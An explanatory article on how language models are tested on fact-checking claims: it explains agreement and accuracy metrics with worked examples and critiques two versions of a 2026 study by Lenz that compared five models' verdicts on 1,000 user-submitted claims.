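# How language models are evaluated on fact-checking real-world claims

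## How models are tested on fact-checking, and how agreement is measured

Fact-checkers investigate public claims and publish a verdict on whether each one is true. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can give a verdict within seconds, and many people now ask them for one. Researchers, companies and fact-checking organisations therefore test the models by giving several of them the same claims and comparing their verdicts with each other or with those of human fact-checkers. Each model's verdict is usually one label from a fixed list, such as True, Mixed or False.

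The score from a fact-checking test depends on both the models and a series of decisions by the evaluator. Those decisions are easiest to see by following one claim through a test.

### One claim from start to finish

Take an invented example. Someone writes online: "Unbelievable. The city blew more on consultants than on fixing our roads last year!"

The evaluator first chooses where the test claims come from. Some evaluators use claims that the public sends to a fact-checking service. Others use politicians' statements that professionals have already rated, or false stories that they pick on purpose. The source determines the mix of true and false claims, which affects nearly every statistic computed later. A collection that professionals have already checked leans towards doubtful claims, because fact-checkers look for those. An old claim comes with a published verdict, but that verdict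 may have been in the models' training data. A claim from last week probably has no professional verdict yet, so an evaluator who wants recent claims usually has no such verdicts to compare the models' answers with.

Many evaluators then rewrite the post as a neutral statement, such as "In 2025 the city of Norvale spent more on consultants than on road repairs," so every model receives the same checkable sentence. But the rewriter has already decided which city and year the post meant, and that "fixing our roads" excludes building new ones. A different reading might change the verdict. People who consult a chatbot also tend to type something closer to the angry original, so results on the neutral version may not apply to them.

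The evaluator then puts the statement into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The evaluator chooses whether to give a date as of which the model should judge the statement, whether to define the labels, and whether to ask for reasoning before the verdict or only a one-word verdict. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, also told the models who had made each statement. Definitions matter most in the middle of a scale. Suppose Norvale's consultants cost more than its road repairs only if one large computer contract counts as consulting. Two models could interpret the budget the same way and still answer "Mostly True" and "Mixed" because the prompt doesn't define the boundary between those labels.

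Search access lets a model look things up on the web before it answers. A model without it can use only what it learned in training, which would not include a budget published last month. But when a model has search access, the test also measures the search engine and the choice of sources, not just the model's judgement.

Search also allows leakage, where the model finds or remembers a published verdict on the claim instead of judging the evidence. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, tried to limit this by removing well-known fact-checking sites from the search results, along with any snippet containing words such as "debunk". Such a filter doesn't stop the model from using verdicts it memorised in training. Leakage is not a problem if the test is meant to show whether a chatbot can give readers the right answer, since finding the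 right fact-check serves them well. But if the test is meant to show whether the model can weigh evidence, a researcher learns little when the model finds an existing verdict.

The evaluator needs a label from each answer. Under forced choice, the model must pick a verdict from the list and may not say that it does not know. This gives every model the same options, but the results don't distinguish a blind guess from a well-founded verdict. Alternatively, the evaluator can permit abstention, for example through an extra label "Not Enough Information". Models may differ in how readily they use such a label, and the evaluator must decide how to score it. If the model writes a paragraph instead of a label, a person or another model has to assign one, which adds a second judgement with its own errors. Some answers are unusable, and the evaluator can retry them, count them as wrong or drop the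 claim for every model. Dropping claims means all models are still scored on the same set, but it may remove the difficult ones.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions. An evaluator who asks each model only once cannot tell a lasting difference between two models from this variation. To detect the variation, the evaluator must give the same model the same claim again under identical settings.

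### Agreeing with each other, agreeing with fact-checkers, being right

Suppose four out of five models label the Norvale claim False. The evaluator can compare that verdict with the fifth model's answer, a fact-checker's rating, or the city's accounts. These comparisons measure different things, but reports of such tests often don't distinguish between them.

Measuring whether models agree with each other requires no answer key, so it takes less work and can be done on new claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a study from the fact-checking platform Lenz, compared five models without reference verdicts. When one model answers True and another False, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement reveals something about error. Agreement reveals much less, because both models may be wrong. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational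 Linguistics*, the standard survey of agreement measures in that field, point out that two witnesses of the same event may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Language models are trained on overlapping text and, if they can search, search the same web, so they have many chances to make the same mistakes.

To measure how often models agree with human fact-checkers, evaluators compare the model's verdict on each claim with a reference verdict, often from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. They usually call the resulting score accuracy, but strictly speaking it measures how well a model reproduces an organisation's labels, including its rules for applying them. For example, some fact-checkers have a separate label for claims that are both false and ridiculous. A model that answers "False" to one of these claims is marked wrong, even though it correctly judged the claim to be false.

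Most readers want to know whether the models are right, but a test can only compare the models' answers with some stand-in for the truth. A professional fact-checker's verdict is a good stand-in when a document settles the claim, as the accounts might for Norvale. It is a weaker one when the claim falls on the border between "Mostly True" and "Mixed", where a second professional might have chosen differently, or when new evidence has appeared since the fact-checker published.

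### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of claims on which two models give the same verdict. With more than two models, researchers can compute this for each pair (pairwise agreement) and average the results. They can also report the panel disagreement rate, the share of claims on which the models do not all give the same verdict. These two figures can differ widely on the same data. If four of five models answer True and the fifth answers False, six of the ten pairs agree, but the panel disagreement rate counts the claim as a disagreement. Adding a model to the panel can raise this rate but never lower it.

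Artstein and Poesio give two reasons why percent agreement is hard to compare across studies. The first is that studies use different numbers of labels. Two models that chose labels at random, with equal probability, would agree on half of all claims if there were two labels, but on only a fifth if there were five. Chance alone therefore produces more agreement on a True/False scale than on a finer one. The second reason is that one label may be far more common than the rest.

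A small hypothetical test shows how much the second cause can matter. Two models label each of ten claims True or False.

| | Claims 1–8 | Claim 9 | Claim 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | True | False | True |
| Model B | True | True | False |

The two models agree on eight claims out of ten, so percent agreement is 80%. Each model answers True nine times in ten. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would answer True on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both would answer False on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would therefore agree on 82% of claims by chance, slightly more than the 80% observed.

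Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the amount by which the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Here it is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. If each model had answered True five times and False five times, and they had still agreed on eight claims, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.6.

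*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of models used as safety raters, treats a result like this as a possible distortion, because a dominant label can lower the coefficient even when raters agree on almost every item. The study therefore reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is appropriate. They take reliability to mean being able to tell the categories apart, and when nearly every claim is True, two raters can agree most of the time without being able to do so. They show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also assigned to the same claims. In the example, the two models each marked one claim False, but they chose different claims, so that proportion is zero.

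For fact-checking, the second view seems better. A checker that marks every claim True is useless, however often it agrees with another checker. Still, a low kappa on lopsided data depends on very few claims. If Model B had put its single False on claim 9 instead of claim 10, kappa would have been 1 instead of −0.11. Ten claims is a very small test, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) makes the same point about lopsided sets of 100 texts, where changing one label can change a chance-corrected coefficient a lot.

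### Krippendorff's alpha and its thresholds

Kappa in its original form handles two raters and treats every mismatch alike. Panels usually have more than two models, and a clash between True and False is plainly worse than one between True and Mostly True. Krippendorff's alpha deals with both problems. It works with disagreement instead of agreement, and Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

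alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It accepts any number of raters and allows missing verdicts, so a study can keep claims that one of the models failed to judge. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict, whereas alpha pools all the verdicts. In the example, the pool holds 18 Trues and 2 Falses. Two verdicts drawn from it at random without replacement differ with probability 2 × 18 × 2 / (20 × 19), or 0.189. The models differed on 20% of the claims, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.189, or about −0.06.

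The ordinal version is for labels that have an order. It weights each mismatch by the squared distance between the two labels. The distance is the number of verdicts at both labels and every label in between, minus half the verdicts at the two labels themselves. Suppose a pool of 20 verdicts contains 8 True, 4 Mostly True, 2 Mixed, 2 Mostly False and 4 False. The distance from True to Mostly True is 12 − 6 = 6, which squares to 36. The distance from True to False is 20 − 6 = 14, which squares to 196, so that mismatch counts more than five times as much. Distances between neighbouring labels also vary. The squared distance between Mixed and Mostly False is only 4, because few verdicts have those labels.

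The value of alpha depends on which version is used. In Krippendorff's worked example, where four observers sort items into five categories, alpha is 0.743 when all mismatches count equally and 0.815 with ordinal weights. An alpha reported without its version is therefore hard to compare with others.

Researchers commonly read an alpha of 0.80 or more as good reliability, and a value between 0.667 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions only. These thresholds are conventions. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the higher one to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, a field in which people sort texts into categories and researchers then look for correlations. Krippendorff had observed that the correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. He later described even 0.80 as a rather low standard. A scale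 popular in medicine labels anything from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", so an agreement of 0.7 is substantial on that scale but supports only tentative conclusions under the thresholds above.

Reidsma and Carletta reject a single cut-off for alpha because the same value can result from very different kinds of disagreement. A model that consistently answers "Mostly True" where the others answer "True" lowers alpha, and so does a model that makes random errors. Evaluators have to examine the individual verdicts to distinguish the two. If the disagreement is consistent, they can describe the pattern and perhaps correct it with a better definition.

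### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of claims on which a model's verdict matches the reference verdict. In the ten-claim example, if a fact-checker rated the first eight claims True and the last two False, each model would match the fact-checker on nine claims, an accuracy of 90%, even though the two models agree with each other no better than chance. A third model that answered True to every claim without reading it would score 80%.

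Macro F1 is meant to expose that third model. It is calculated from the precision and recall for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that match the reference verdict. Recall is the share of claims with that reference verdict that the model labels correctly. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

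For Model A, the label True has a precision of 8/9 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.94. The label False has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/2, because the model missed claim 10, giving an F1 of 0.67. The average of the two, the macro F1, is 0.80. The model that always answers True has an F1 of 0.89 for True and, by the usual convention, 0 for False, which it never used. Its macro F1 is 0.44, far below its accuracy of 80%.

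Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers calculate macro F1 in two ways. Some average the F1 scores, as above, while others average precision and recall first and then combine those averages. The second method gives Model A 0.84 instead of 0.80, and Opitz and Burst show that the gap can reach 0.5 in extreme cases.

Abstentions complicate both accuracy and macro F1. If Model A had answered "Not Enough Information" on claim 10, its accuracy would be 90% if the abstention counted as a miss and 100% if the claim were left out. DeVerna and colleagues left the abstention label out of the macro F1 average because no claim in their set had "Not Enough Information" as its reference verdict.

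## One thousand user claims and one-word verdicts: the Lenz study of May 2026

Kosta Jordanov, the chief executive of Lenz, and his colleagues have published two versions of *Beyond Benchmarks*. Jordanov wrote the first alone and released it on 21 May 2026. Its main finding was that five leading AI systems failed to agree on 67% of 1,000 claims that members of the public had submitted to Lenz. Lenz is a fact-checking company, so it gains if readers conclude that asking a single chatbot is not enough. But Jordanov left Lenz's own verdicts out of the analysis and published every claim with all five answers.

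On 28 May Jordanov posted the paper, *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and answered critics there under the username kostaj. Many of the objections concerned the study's design, and Jordanov and colleagues replaced this version with a redesigned one in August.

### How the study worked

The claims were the 1,000 most recent submissions that passed Lenz's filters, all made on or after 15 February 2026. Jordanov excluded private claims, near-duplicates, submissions from staff or software, and any claim for which one of the five systems returned no usable label after a retry.

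Lenz had already rewritten each claim as a neutral statement tied to the date of submission. In Jordanov's example, a user's complaint that Canada was jailing Christians for quoting the Bible became a statement that the authorities had jailed people for quoting it in public "because of their Christian beliefs". But the new wording explicitly states a motive, which the models then had to judge.

Three of the systems had no search access: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The other two, Gemini 3 Pro with Google search and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, could search the web.

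The prompt contained the claim, its date and an instruction to answer with exactly one of four labels: True, Mostly True, Misleading or False. It did not define the labels, and it ended with "No explanations, no qualifiers." The models could not abstain. Jordanov limited GPT-5.4, Opus and Sonar Pro to 16 tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is enough for a label but not for written reasoning. Both Gemini configurations had 1,024 tokens, because lower limits had caused errors. Each system judged each claim once.

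### What the five systems answered

All five systems gave the same label on 328 of the 1,000 claims. Exactly four agreed on 224 claims, exactly three on 316, and no more than two on the remaining 132. The systems therefore failed to agree unanimously on 672 claims, or 67%. Average agreement across the ten possible pairs of systems was 60%, so randomly swapping one system for another would change the label on about 40% of the claims.

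On 329 of the claims where the systems disagreed, the labels were no more than one step apart, such as True and Mostly True. On 343 claims, 34% of the total, at least two labels were two or more steps apart, which Jordanov calls substantive disagreement. These include 211 claims, 21% of the total, on which at least one system answered True and another answered False. On Hacker News, Jordanov accepted that 34% or 21% might have made a better headline than 67%.

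Krippendorff's alpha, in its ordinal version, was 0.639, just short of the conventional 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

The systems also used the scale in very different ways:

| | Either middle label | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Sonar Pro | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini with search | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| Gemini without search | 6% | 54% | 40% |

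A reader on Hacker News counted the two middle labels together and found that Opus used them on 45.1% of the claims and Gemini without search on 6.0%. Jordanov replied that Gemini seems calibrated to be confident and Opus to be careful.

This difference alone guarantees a lot of disagreement. Opus gave a middle label to 451 claims. Even if all 60 of Gemini's middle labels fell on those same claims, Gemini would still have chosen True or False for the other 391. The two models disagreed on about 470 claims, so at least four-fifths of their disagreements are between a middle label from Opus and a True or False from Gemini. Some of these probably reflect different beliefs about the facts. In others, the models may hold the same view, but Opus labels it "Mostly True" and Gemini labels it "True". Readers can't tell these cases apart from one-word answers.

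Gemini's rare use of the middle labels also weakens Jordanov's finding that the panel "fractures" in the middle of the scale. Of the 328 unanimous verdicts, 204 were True, 120 were False, four were Misleading and none was Mostly True. But a unanimous verdict has to include Gemini's, and Gemini without search used each middle label on about 3% of the claims. The panel therefore could not have reached more than about 30 unanimous Mostly True verdicts, however clear-cut the claims were.

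### Gemini with and without search

Comparing the two Gemini configurations is the closest the study comes to a controlled test of search. Both used the same underlying model, prompt and output limit, but only one could search Google. They gave the same label to 75% of the claims, the highest agreement of any pair. With search, Gemini answered False less often (35% of claims instead of 40%) and Misleading more often (9% instead of 3%).

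Gemini may have changed some of the verdicts in the other 25% simply because it was answering a second time, rather than because of search. Jordanov set Gemini's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. This reduces such variation but doesn't reliably remove it, and Jordanov warns that a rerun with the same models and prompts would produce somewhat different numbers.

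Repeat runs would separate the two explanations. If Jordanov had run the 1,000 claims through Gemini without search twice and the two runs had agreed on 97% of them, search would account for most of the 25% gap. If they had agreed on only 80%, most of the gap would be ordinary variation. Several people on Hacker News asked for this measurement, and Jordanov said the next version would include it.

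Even with repeat runs, the comparison could not show whether search improved the verdicts. The label stayed the same on 75% of claims, and one commenter argued that search was therefore not improving fact-checking on those claims. But Gemini may have been right about many of them before it searched. Where the label changed, Jordanov had no reference verdicts to distinguish corrections from new mistakes.

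### The objections, and Jordanov's replies

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, posted an early, detailed criticism and a searchable copy of the data. He pointed out that the prompt contained no guidance on how to apply the labels. Other commenters added that the labels overlap, since a statement can be both true and misleading, and that it isn't obvious which label fits a mostly false claim. One of Willison's examples was a claim that incomplete forms are "among the most common reasons" for rejected Egyptian visa applications. The models split between True and Mostly True, which are effectively the same answer for a claim worded so loosely.

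Jordanov replied that early trials had included a longer prompt that explained each label, but that longer prompts lead to arguments about their exact wording. Jordanov added that 21% of the claims received both True and False verdicts, regardless of how the middle labels are interpreted.

The 21% figure is harder to dismiss, but it also includes some disputes about wording. One claim stated that the writer Ruskin Bond was born in 1934 in "Kasauli, Himachal Pradesh, India". Opus and Gemini answered True, and GPT-5.4 answered False. Kasauli is in the state of Himachal Pradesh today but was not in 1934, as a commenter worked out, so two models could both have this information and still choose opposite labels.

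#### Events that the models could not know about

Willison's best example was the claim that Ukraine carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. The panel split between True and False. Three of the five systems had no search access and had finished training before that date. Willison argued that the only correct answer for them was that they could not verify the claim, and the prompt did not allow that answer.

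The claim is hard to judge even for a system that can search. ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), from an organisation that tracks armed conflicts, dates a major attack with more than 120 drones to the night of 16–17 May. NV's *New explosions rock Moscow just days after historic drone assault* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Moscow's mayor on at least two more drones shot down around 19 May. A strict checker who found nothing for the 18th would answer False, while one who allowed for an error of a day or so might answer Mostly True. According to one commenter, the two systems with search also disagreed about it. Lenz updated the claim's page in July, so the link that commenters used now leads to a different claim, *Ukraine carried out a drone attack on Moscow, Russia on July 12* (2026).

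Jordanov replied that many of the claims did not concern recent events, and that Gemini with search and Sonar Pro still disagreed on 42% of the claims. This shows that the training cutoff can't be the whole explanation. But much of that disagreement again comes from how the two systems use the scale. Sonar Pro gave a middle label to 391 claims and Gemini with search to 129, so in at least 262 of their roughly 420 disagreements, Sonar Pro chose a middle label and Gemini chose True or False.

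In other cases the two systems may have read the claim differently. Willison found one example, a claim that researchers estimate the average person swallows about 5 grams of plastic a week. Gemini with search answered Misleading, and Sonar Pro answered Mostly True. A commenter noted that some researchers did make that estimate, but that it was badly wrong. The right label depends on whether the claim is that researchers made the estimate or that people swallow that much plastic.

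Still, mixing systems with and without search produced some of the sharpest splits. Jordanov's appendix lists twenty of the claims with the widest spread. On five of them, both systems with search gave verdicts at one end of the scale, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini without search gave verdicts at the other. Four of the five are below.

| Claim (shortened) | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini | Gemini with search | Sonar Pro |
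| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zelensky was nominated for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize | False | Mostly True | False | True | True |
| The company SIGMAS raised $1 million in seed funding in 2026 | False | Misleading | False | True | True |
| A gender-equality index has a data field called "required annual change" | True | Mostly True | True | False | False |
| Papers exist on a specialised method for analysing ocean currents | True | Mostly True | True | False | False |

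On the first two claims, the systems with search probably found news that the others could not have known. The last two claims concern obscure documents. The systems with search may have found nothing and answered False, while the others judged the claims plausible and answered True. These splits are a poor measure of how well the models weigh evidence, because the models had different evidence.

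#### Forecasts and matters of opinion

Some of the claims had no settled answer when the models judged them. One was that AI will cause widespread job losses among software engineers, and another was that the Neptune Deep gas field will start deliveries in 2027. Others depended on a judgement, such as whether Papua New Guinea has "very few" female members of parliament, or whether Anaximander was the first scientist in recorded history. Nobody knows whether extraterrestrial life exists somewhere in the universe, but GPT-5.4 and Opus rated the claim that it does Misleading, and the other three models rated it False.

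Jordanov agreed that some claims were about the future and replied that real users ask such things. Jordanov also considered most of the claims objective enough for human experts to classify if they can do research. The commenter who had raised the point answered that a lack of agreement means little when there is no single correct answer. Both points seem right only if variation between chatbots is kept separate from factual error. A person who asks about job losses does get a different answer depending on the chatbot, but that difference doesn't show that either chatbot has a fact wrong.

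#### The missing "don't know"

The lack of an option to abstain drew the most heated criticism. Jordanov disclosed that early trials had included a fifth label, Abstain, which some models used heavily. Jordanov dropped it because it "felt" as if they were avoiding hard questions. The paper's stated reason is symmetry. If one model abstains and another gives a verdict, their answers are hard to compare, and a forced choice makes every model do the same task.

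Critics replied that declining to answer is often right, and that a tool for checking misinformation needs to be able to do so. One accused Jordanov of coercing the results. Another suspected that the aim was to show that AI can't replace Lenz. Jordanov conceded that "I don't know" is often better than a forced answer, but pointed out that many commercial systems produce an answer regardless. He said a later study might offer the option.

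How much this matters depends on how many claims the models were guessing at. Three models that each picked True or False at random would all agree only a quarter of the time. Real models don't guess at random and may lean the same way, but a set with many unknowable claims will produce a high disagreement rate even from models that would all have abstained if they could. Jordanov could have measured this by running the same 1,000 claims with and without the Abstain label and counting how many of the 672 splits disappeared.

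Willison also recommended letting the models write out their reasoning before the verdict, because this tends to improve their answers and would show why they differed. Jordanov agreed to try it.

### Does disagreement set a minimum error rate?

Jordanov had no reference verdicts, but argued that the disagreement still gives a lower bound on how often the models are wrong. Only one of the four labels can be correct for a given claim, so at least one model is wrong whenever the panel splits, which happened on 67% of the claims. Even if the most popular label is always correct, at least two models are wrong on 45% of the claims and at least three on 13%.

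The three percentages sum to 125%, so the five models together gave an average of at least 1.25 wrong labels per claim. That is an average error rate of at least 25% per model.

The argument is easiest to test with two models. Call their error rates e1 and e2, and let d be the share of claims on which they disagree. If only one label can be correct, then on every claim where they disagree at least one of them has made an error. The disagreements therefore all fall within the claims that one model or the other got wrong, and those make up at most e1 + e2 of the total. So:

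d ≤ e1 + e2

Opus and Gemini without search disagreed on 47% of the claims. Their error rates must then sum to at least 47%, so at least one of them must be wrong on 23.5% or more. The inequality gives no upper limit on the error rates, because two models that give the same wrong verdicts on the same claims never disagree, however often they are wrong.

The logic is sound, but the premise is doubtful for this study. Suppose that on a share m of the claims the two models choose different labels and both labels are acceptable, as with True and Mostly True for the Egyptian visa claim. Those disagreements involve no error, so the inequality weakens to d − m ≤ e1 + e2. If m were 20% for Opus and Gemini, the minimum for their combined error would fall from 47% to 27%. Nobody knows m, and it could be large because the labels are undefined. If no one-step difference involves an error, the share of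 claims with at least one error falls from 67% to 34%, and the Ruskin Bond claim suggests that even some True/False splits involve no error.

When none of the four labels is correct for a forecast, every answer counts as an error. The inequality still holds, but such an error doesn't mean the model got a fact wrong.

Jordanov partly acknowledges this. In the paper's limitations section, he describes the 67% as a floor on inconsistency under the four labels and grants that a two-step gap can come from different readings of "Misleading". In the August version, Jordanov and colleagues soften the premise, writing that one verdict is correct or at least "most nearly correct".

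### Disagreement where there is an answer key

The premise is much safer on multiple-choice exams, where each question has one answer marked correct. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) used two such exams, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry). They took answers that other researchers had collected from many models and calculated how often each pair of models disagreed. Among models with accuracy above 60%, pairs disagreed on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions.

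Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree often. If each answers 70% of the questions correctly, their error rates (e1 + e2) sum to 60%, and they can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of the questions, depending on whether they miss the same ones. Jordanov cites the 16–38% as earlier evidence that leading models disagree. That range should be compared with the rate for pairs in the Lenz study, since the 67% is for a panel of five. Excluding the comparison of Gemini with itself, pairs disagreed on 35% to 47% of the claims. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap between the studies is much smaller than the gap between their headline figures.

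Yang and Wang argue that these differences are systematic, because the prompts were fixed and each model always chose its most probable next word. This is a better control than Jordanov had, since GPT-5.4 and Opus did not accept a custom temperature. But it doesn't show how many answers would change if the question were reworded slightly.

They also examined what happens when researchers use a model's labels as data. In a simulated drug study with a true effect of 1.0, an annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate, at about 94%, but their errors fell mostly on one group of patients, and the resulting estimates were further off, at 0.37 and 1.43.

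Yang and Wang found similar effects in real studies. When eight models rescored student essays from a trial of a literacy programme, the programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using the original human scores. In a study of whether Russian state television credits officials for good economic news, two of the eight models reversed the original conclusion. Using a single model to compare how often two political parties make false claims would carry the same risk, even if the model's overall accuracy was high.

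Disagreement between models can also help find errors, even though it doesn't show how many there are. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used the majority vote of GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the three models disagreed, the less accurate the labels were. A commenter on Hacker News proposed applying the Lenz result by running two cheap models on each claim and passing it to a person when they differ. With pairs from the Lenz panel, that rule would send between 25% and 47% of the claims to a person, and it would miss every claim on which both models made the same mistake.

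## The Lenz study redesigned: search, definitions and reasoning for every model

Jordanov and colleagues published the second version of *Beyond Benchmarks* on 7 August 2026, after changing much of what the Hacker News critics had objected to in May. The new panel of models disagreed on 63% of the claims, compared with 67% in May. Flat contradictions, where one model answers True and another False, fell from 21% of claims to 3%.

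### What changed

| | May 2026 (v1.0) | August 2026 (v1.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 1,000, submitted since 15 February | 1,000, submitted since 1 May |
| Panel | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, Sonar Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research, Grok 4.5 |
| Search access | Two of the five | All five |
| Labels | True, Mostly True, Misleading, False | True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False, False |
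| Definitions | None | One line per label |
| Reasoning before the verdict | None | Two to four sentences |
| Confidence score | None | 1 to 10 |
| Option to abstain | No | No |
| Runs per claim | One | One |

Grok is a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research does several rounds of research before it answers, so the models did different amounts of searching even though they had equal access to search.

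The new definitions are short, and they still overlap. "Mostly True" means that the claim is "largely accurate with minor caveats or omissions", but a largely accurate claim with one small mistake also has "both accurate and inaccurate elements", which is the definition of "Mixed". No definition covers the case where a search finds no evidence for or against a claim. On the claim that no lossless copy of an obscure album exists, five models used all five labels: Grok answered True, Sonar Mostly True, Claude Mixed, GPT Mostly False and Gemini False.

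Jordanov and colleagues kept the forced choice. Besides their earlier argument about symmetry, they argued that a user who gets a refusal still has no result, and that a model can express doubt through its confidence score.

Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer on 145 of the claims, even after a retry. Jordanov and colleagues substituted another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave no usable answer on three of them. They dropped those three, so all their figures are for 997 claims. The results list the substitute's answers under Claude Fable 5, so about one in seven of the verdicts listed there came from a different model. This probably matters little for the panel as a whole, but every figure about Claude mixes answers from two models. The missing answers may not be random, since some of the failures were safety refusals. Both models refused two of the three dropped claims, one about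 jailbreaking a PlayStation 4 and one about chemicals that act on a plant bacterium.

Search also created a risk of leakage, because Lenz publishes its own verdicts on users' claims. Jordanov and colleagues blocked Lenz's site for four of the models, but Gemini's search tool didn't offer that setting. Lenz pages still appeared among the sources in 39 of the 5,000 runs, and in 10 of those the page was Lenz's verdict on the claim being tested. Those 10 runs could have changed the outcome on at most 10 claims, or one percentage point of the headline figure. The block did not cover other fact-checkers' sites.

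### Almost as many splits, but narrower ones

| | May | August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel disagreement rate | 67% | 63% |
| Substantive disagreement | 34% | 23% |
| True against False | 21% | 3% |
| Average pairwise agreement | 60% | 63.5% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.639 | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all mismatches equal | about 0.41 | about 0.47 |

The last row is not in either paper but can be calculated from their label shares and pairwise figures. Its value rises much less than the ordinal alpha. The August models chose different labels nearly as often as the May models did, but the labels were closer together. The widest gap between labels was a single step on 40% of claims, up from 33%.

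The ordinal 0.77 is high enough for tentative conclusions under the usual thresholds. Jordanov and colleagues also point out that human annotators are far from perfect agreement. Those who labelled AVeriTeC, a public collection of 4,568 real-world claims, reached a kappa of 0.619. That figure is better compared with the panel's 0.47 than with the 0.77, because kappa in its basic form counts every mismatch equally, but even then the claims and labels differ.

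Search may explain part of the fall in True/False splits. In May, three of the five systems had no access to information about recent events, and some of the sharpest splits were between them and the two that could search. But the models, claims, labels and prompt changed at the same time, and several of these changes would have reduced True/False splits on their own.

Some True/False splits must have disappeared because the new scale added a label. A model that doubted a claim in May could choose only Misleading or False, whereas in August it could also choose Mostly False. A True/False split requires a False answer, and the share of all answers that were False fell from 30% to 16%, while another 10% were Mostly False. If splits of three steps are included, such as True against Mostly False, the August figure for splits is 11% instead of 3%.

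The claims may also have been different. The May panel unanimously rated 204 claims True and 120 False, while the August panel unanimously rated 273 True and 75 False. Jordanov and colleagues think the August claims probably lean towards being true, but neither set has reference verdicts, so nobody can tell whether the mix of true and false claims changed.

The small change in the headline figure is also hard to interpret. Adding a fifth label makes exact agreement harder, as does replacing one of the two Gemini configurations, which had agreed with each other more than any other pair in May. Search, definitions and reasoning should make agreement easier, so these effects may have largely cancelled out. The difference could also be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (64–70% in May and 60–66% in August).

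Jordanov and colleagues warn that readers can't compare the numbers between versions because the scale changed, and they repeat the warning in the study's list of versions. They could have separated some of the causes of the differences by changing one thing at a time. For instance, running the August models on the August claims with the May prompt would have shown the combined effect of the new labels, definitions and reasoning. Another run with search turned off would have shown the effect of search.

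At least one claim appears in both versions, even though Jordanov and colleagues describe the August set as entirely fresh. The claim is that a gender-equality index has a data field called "required annual change". In May, the systems with search answered False and the others True or Mostly True. In August, when every model could search, GPT and Gemini answered False, Sonar Mostly False, Claude Mixed and Grok True. GPT had answered True in May. Search may well explain the switch, but the August test also used a newer version of GPT and a different prompt.

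Substantive disagreement fell by at least 11 percentage points in seven of the eight subject areas, but not in health. Jordanov had reported it on 29% of health claims in May, and in August it was 30%. Health questions may more often have published evidence on both sides, which would make search less able to settle them. But each version had fewer than 200 health claims, so the margins of error are wide.

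### A larger panel disagrees more often

Average pairwise agreement in the August panel is 63.5%, so two models disagree on about 37% of claims on average. The five models together are not unanimous on 63% of claims. Both figures come from the same answers, and the second is higher because disagreement is more likely among five models than between two.

The published counts make it possible to work out the rate for panels of three and four as well. All five models agreed on 365 claims, exactly four agreed on 246, exactly three on 274, and no more than two on the other 112. There are ten ways to pick three models out of five. When all five agree, all ten of these smaller panels are unanimous. When four agree, four of the ten are unanimous, and when three agree, only one is. The average three-model panel is therefore unanimous on this share of claims:

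(365 × 10 + 246 × 4 + 274 × 1) / (997 × 10) = 49%

It disagrees on the other 51%. The same method gives the rate for four models:

| Models on the panel | Average panel disagreement rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 5 | 63% |

The first figure is the relevant one for someone who has asked one chatbot and wonders whether another would give the same verdict. People less often need to know whether at least one of five chatbots would differ from the rest, which is what the last figure measures.

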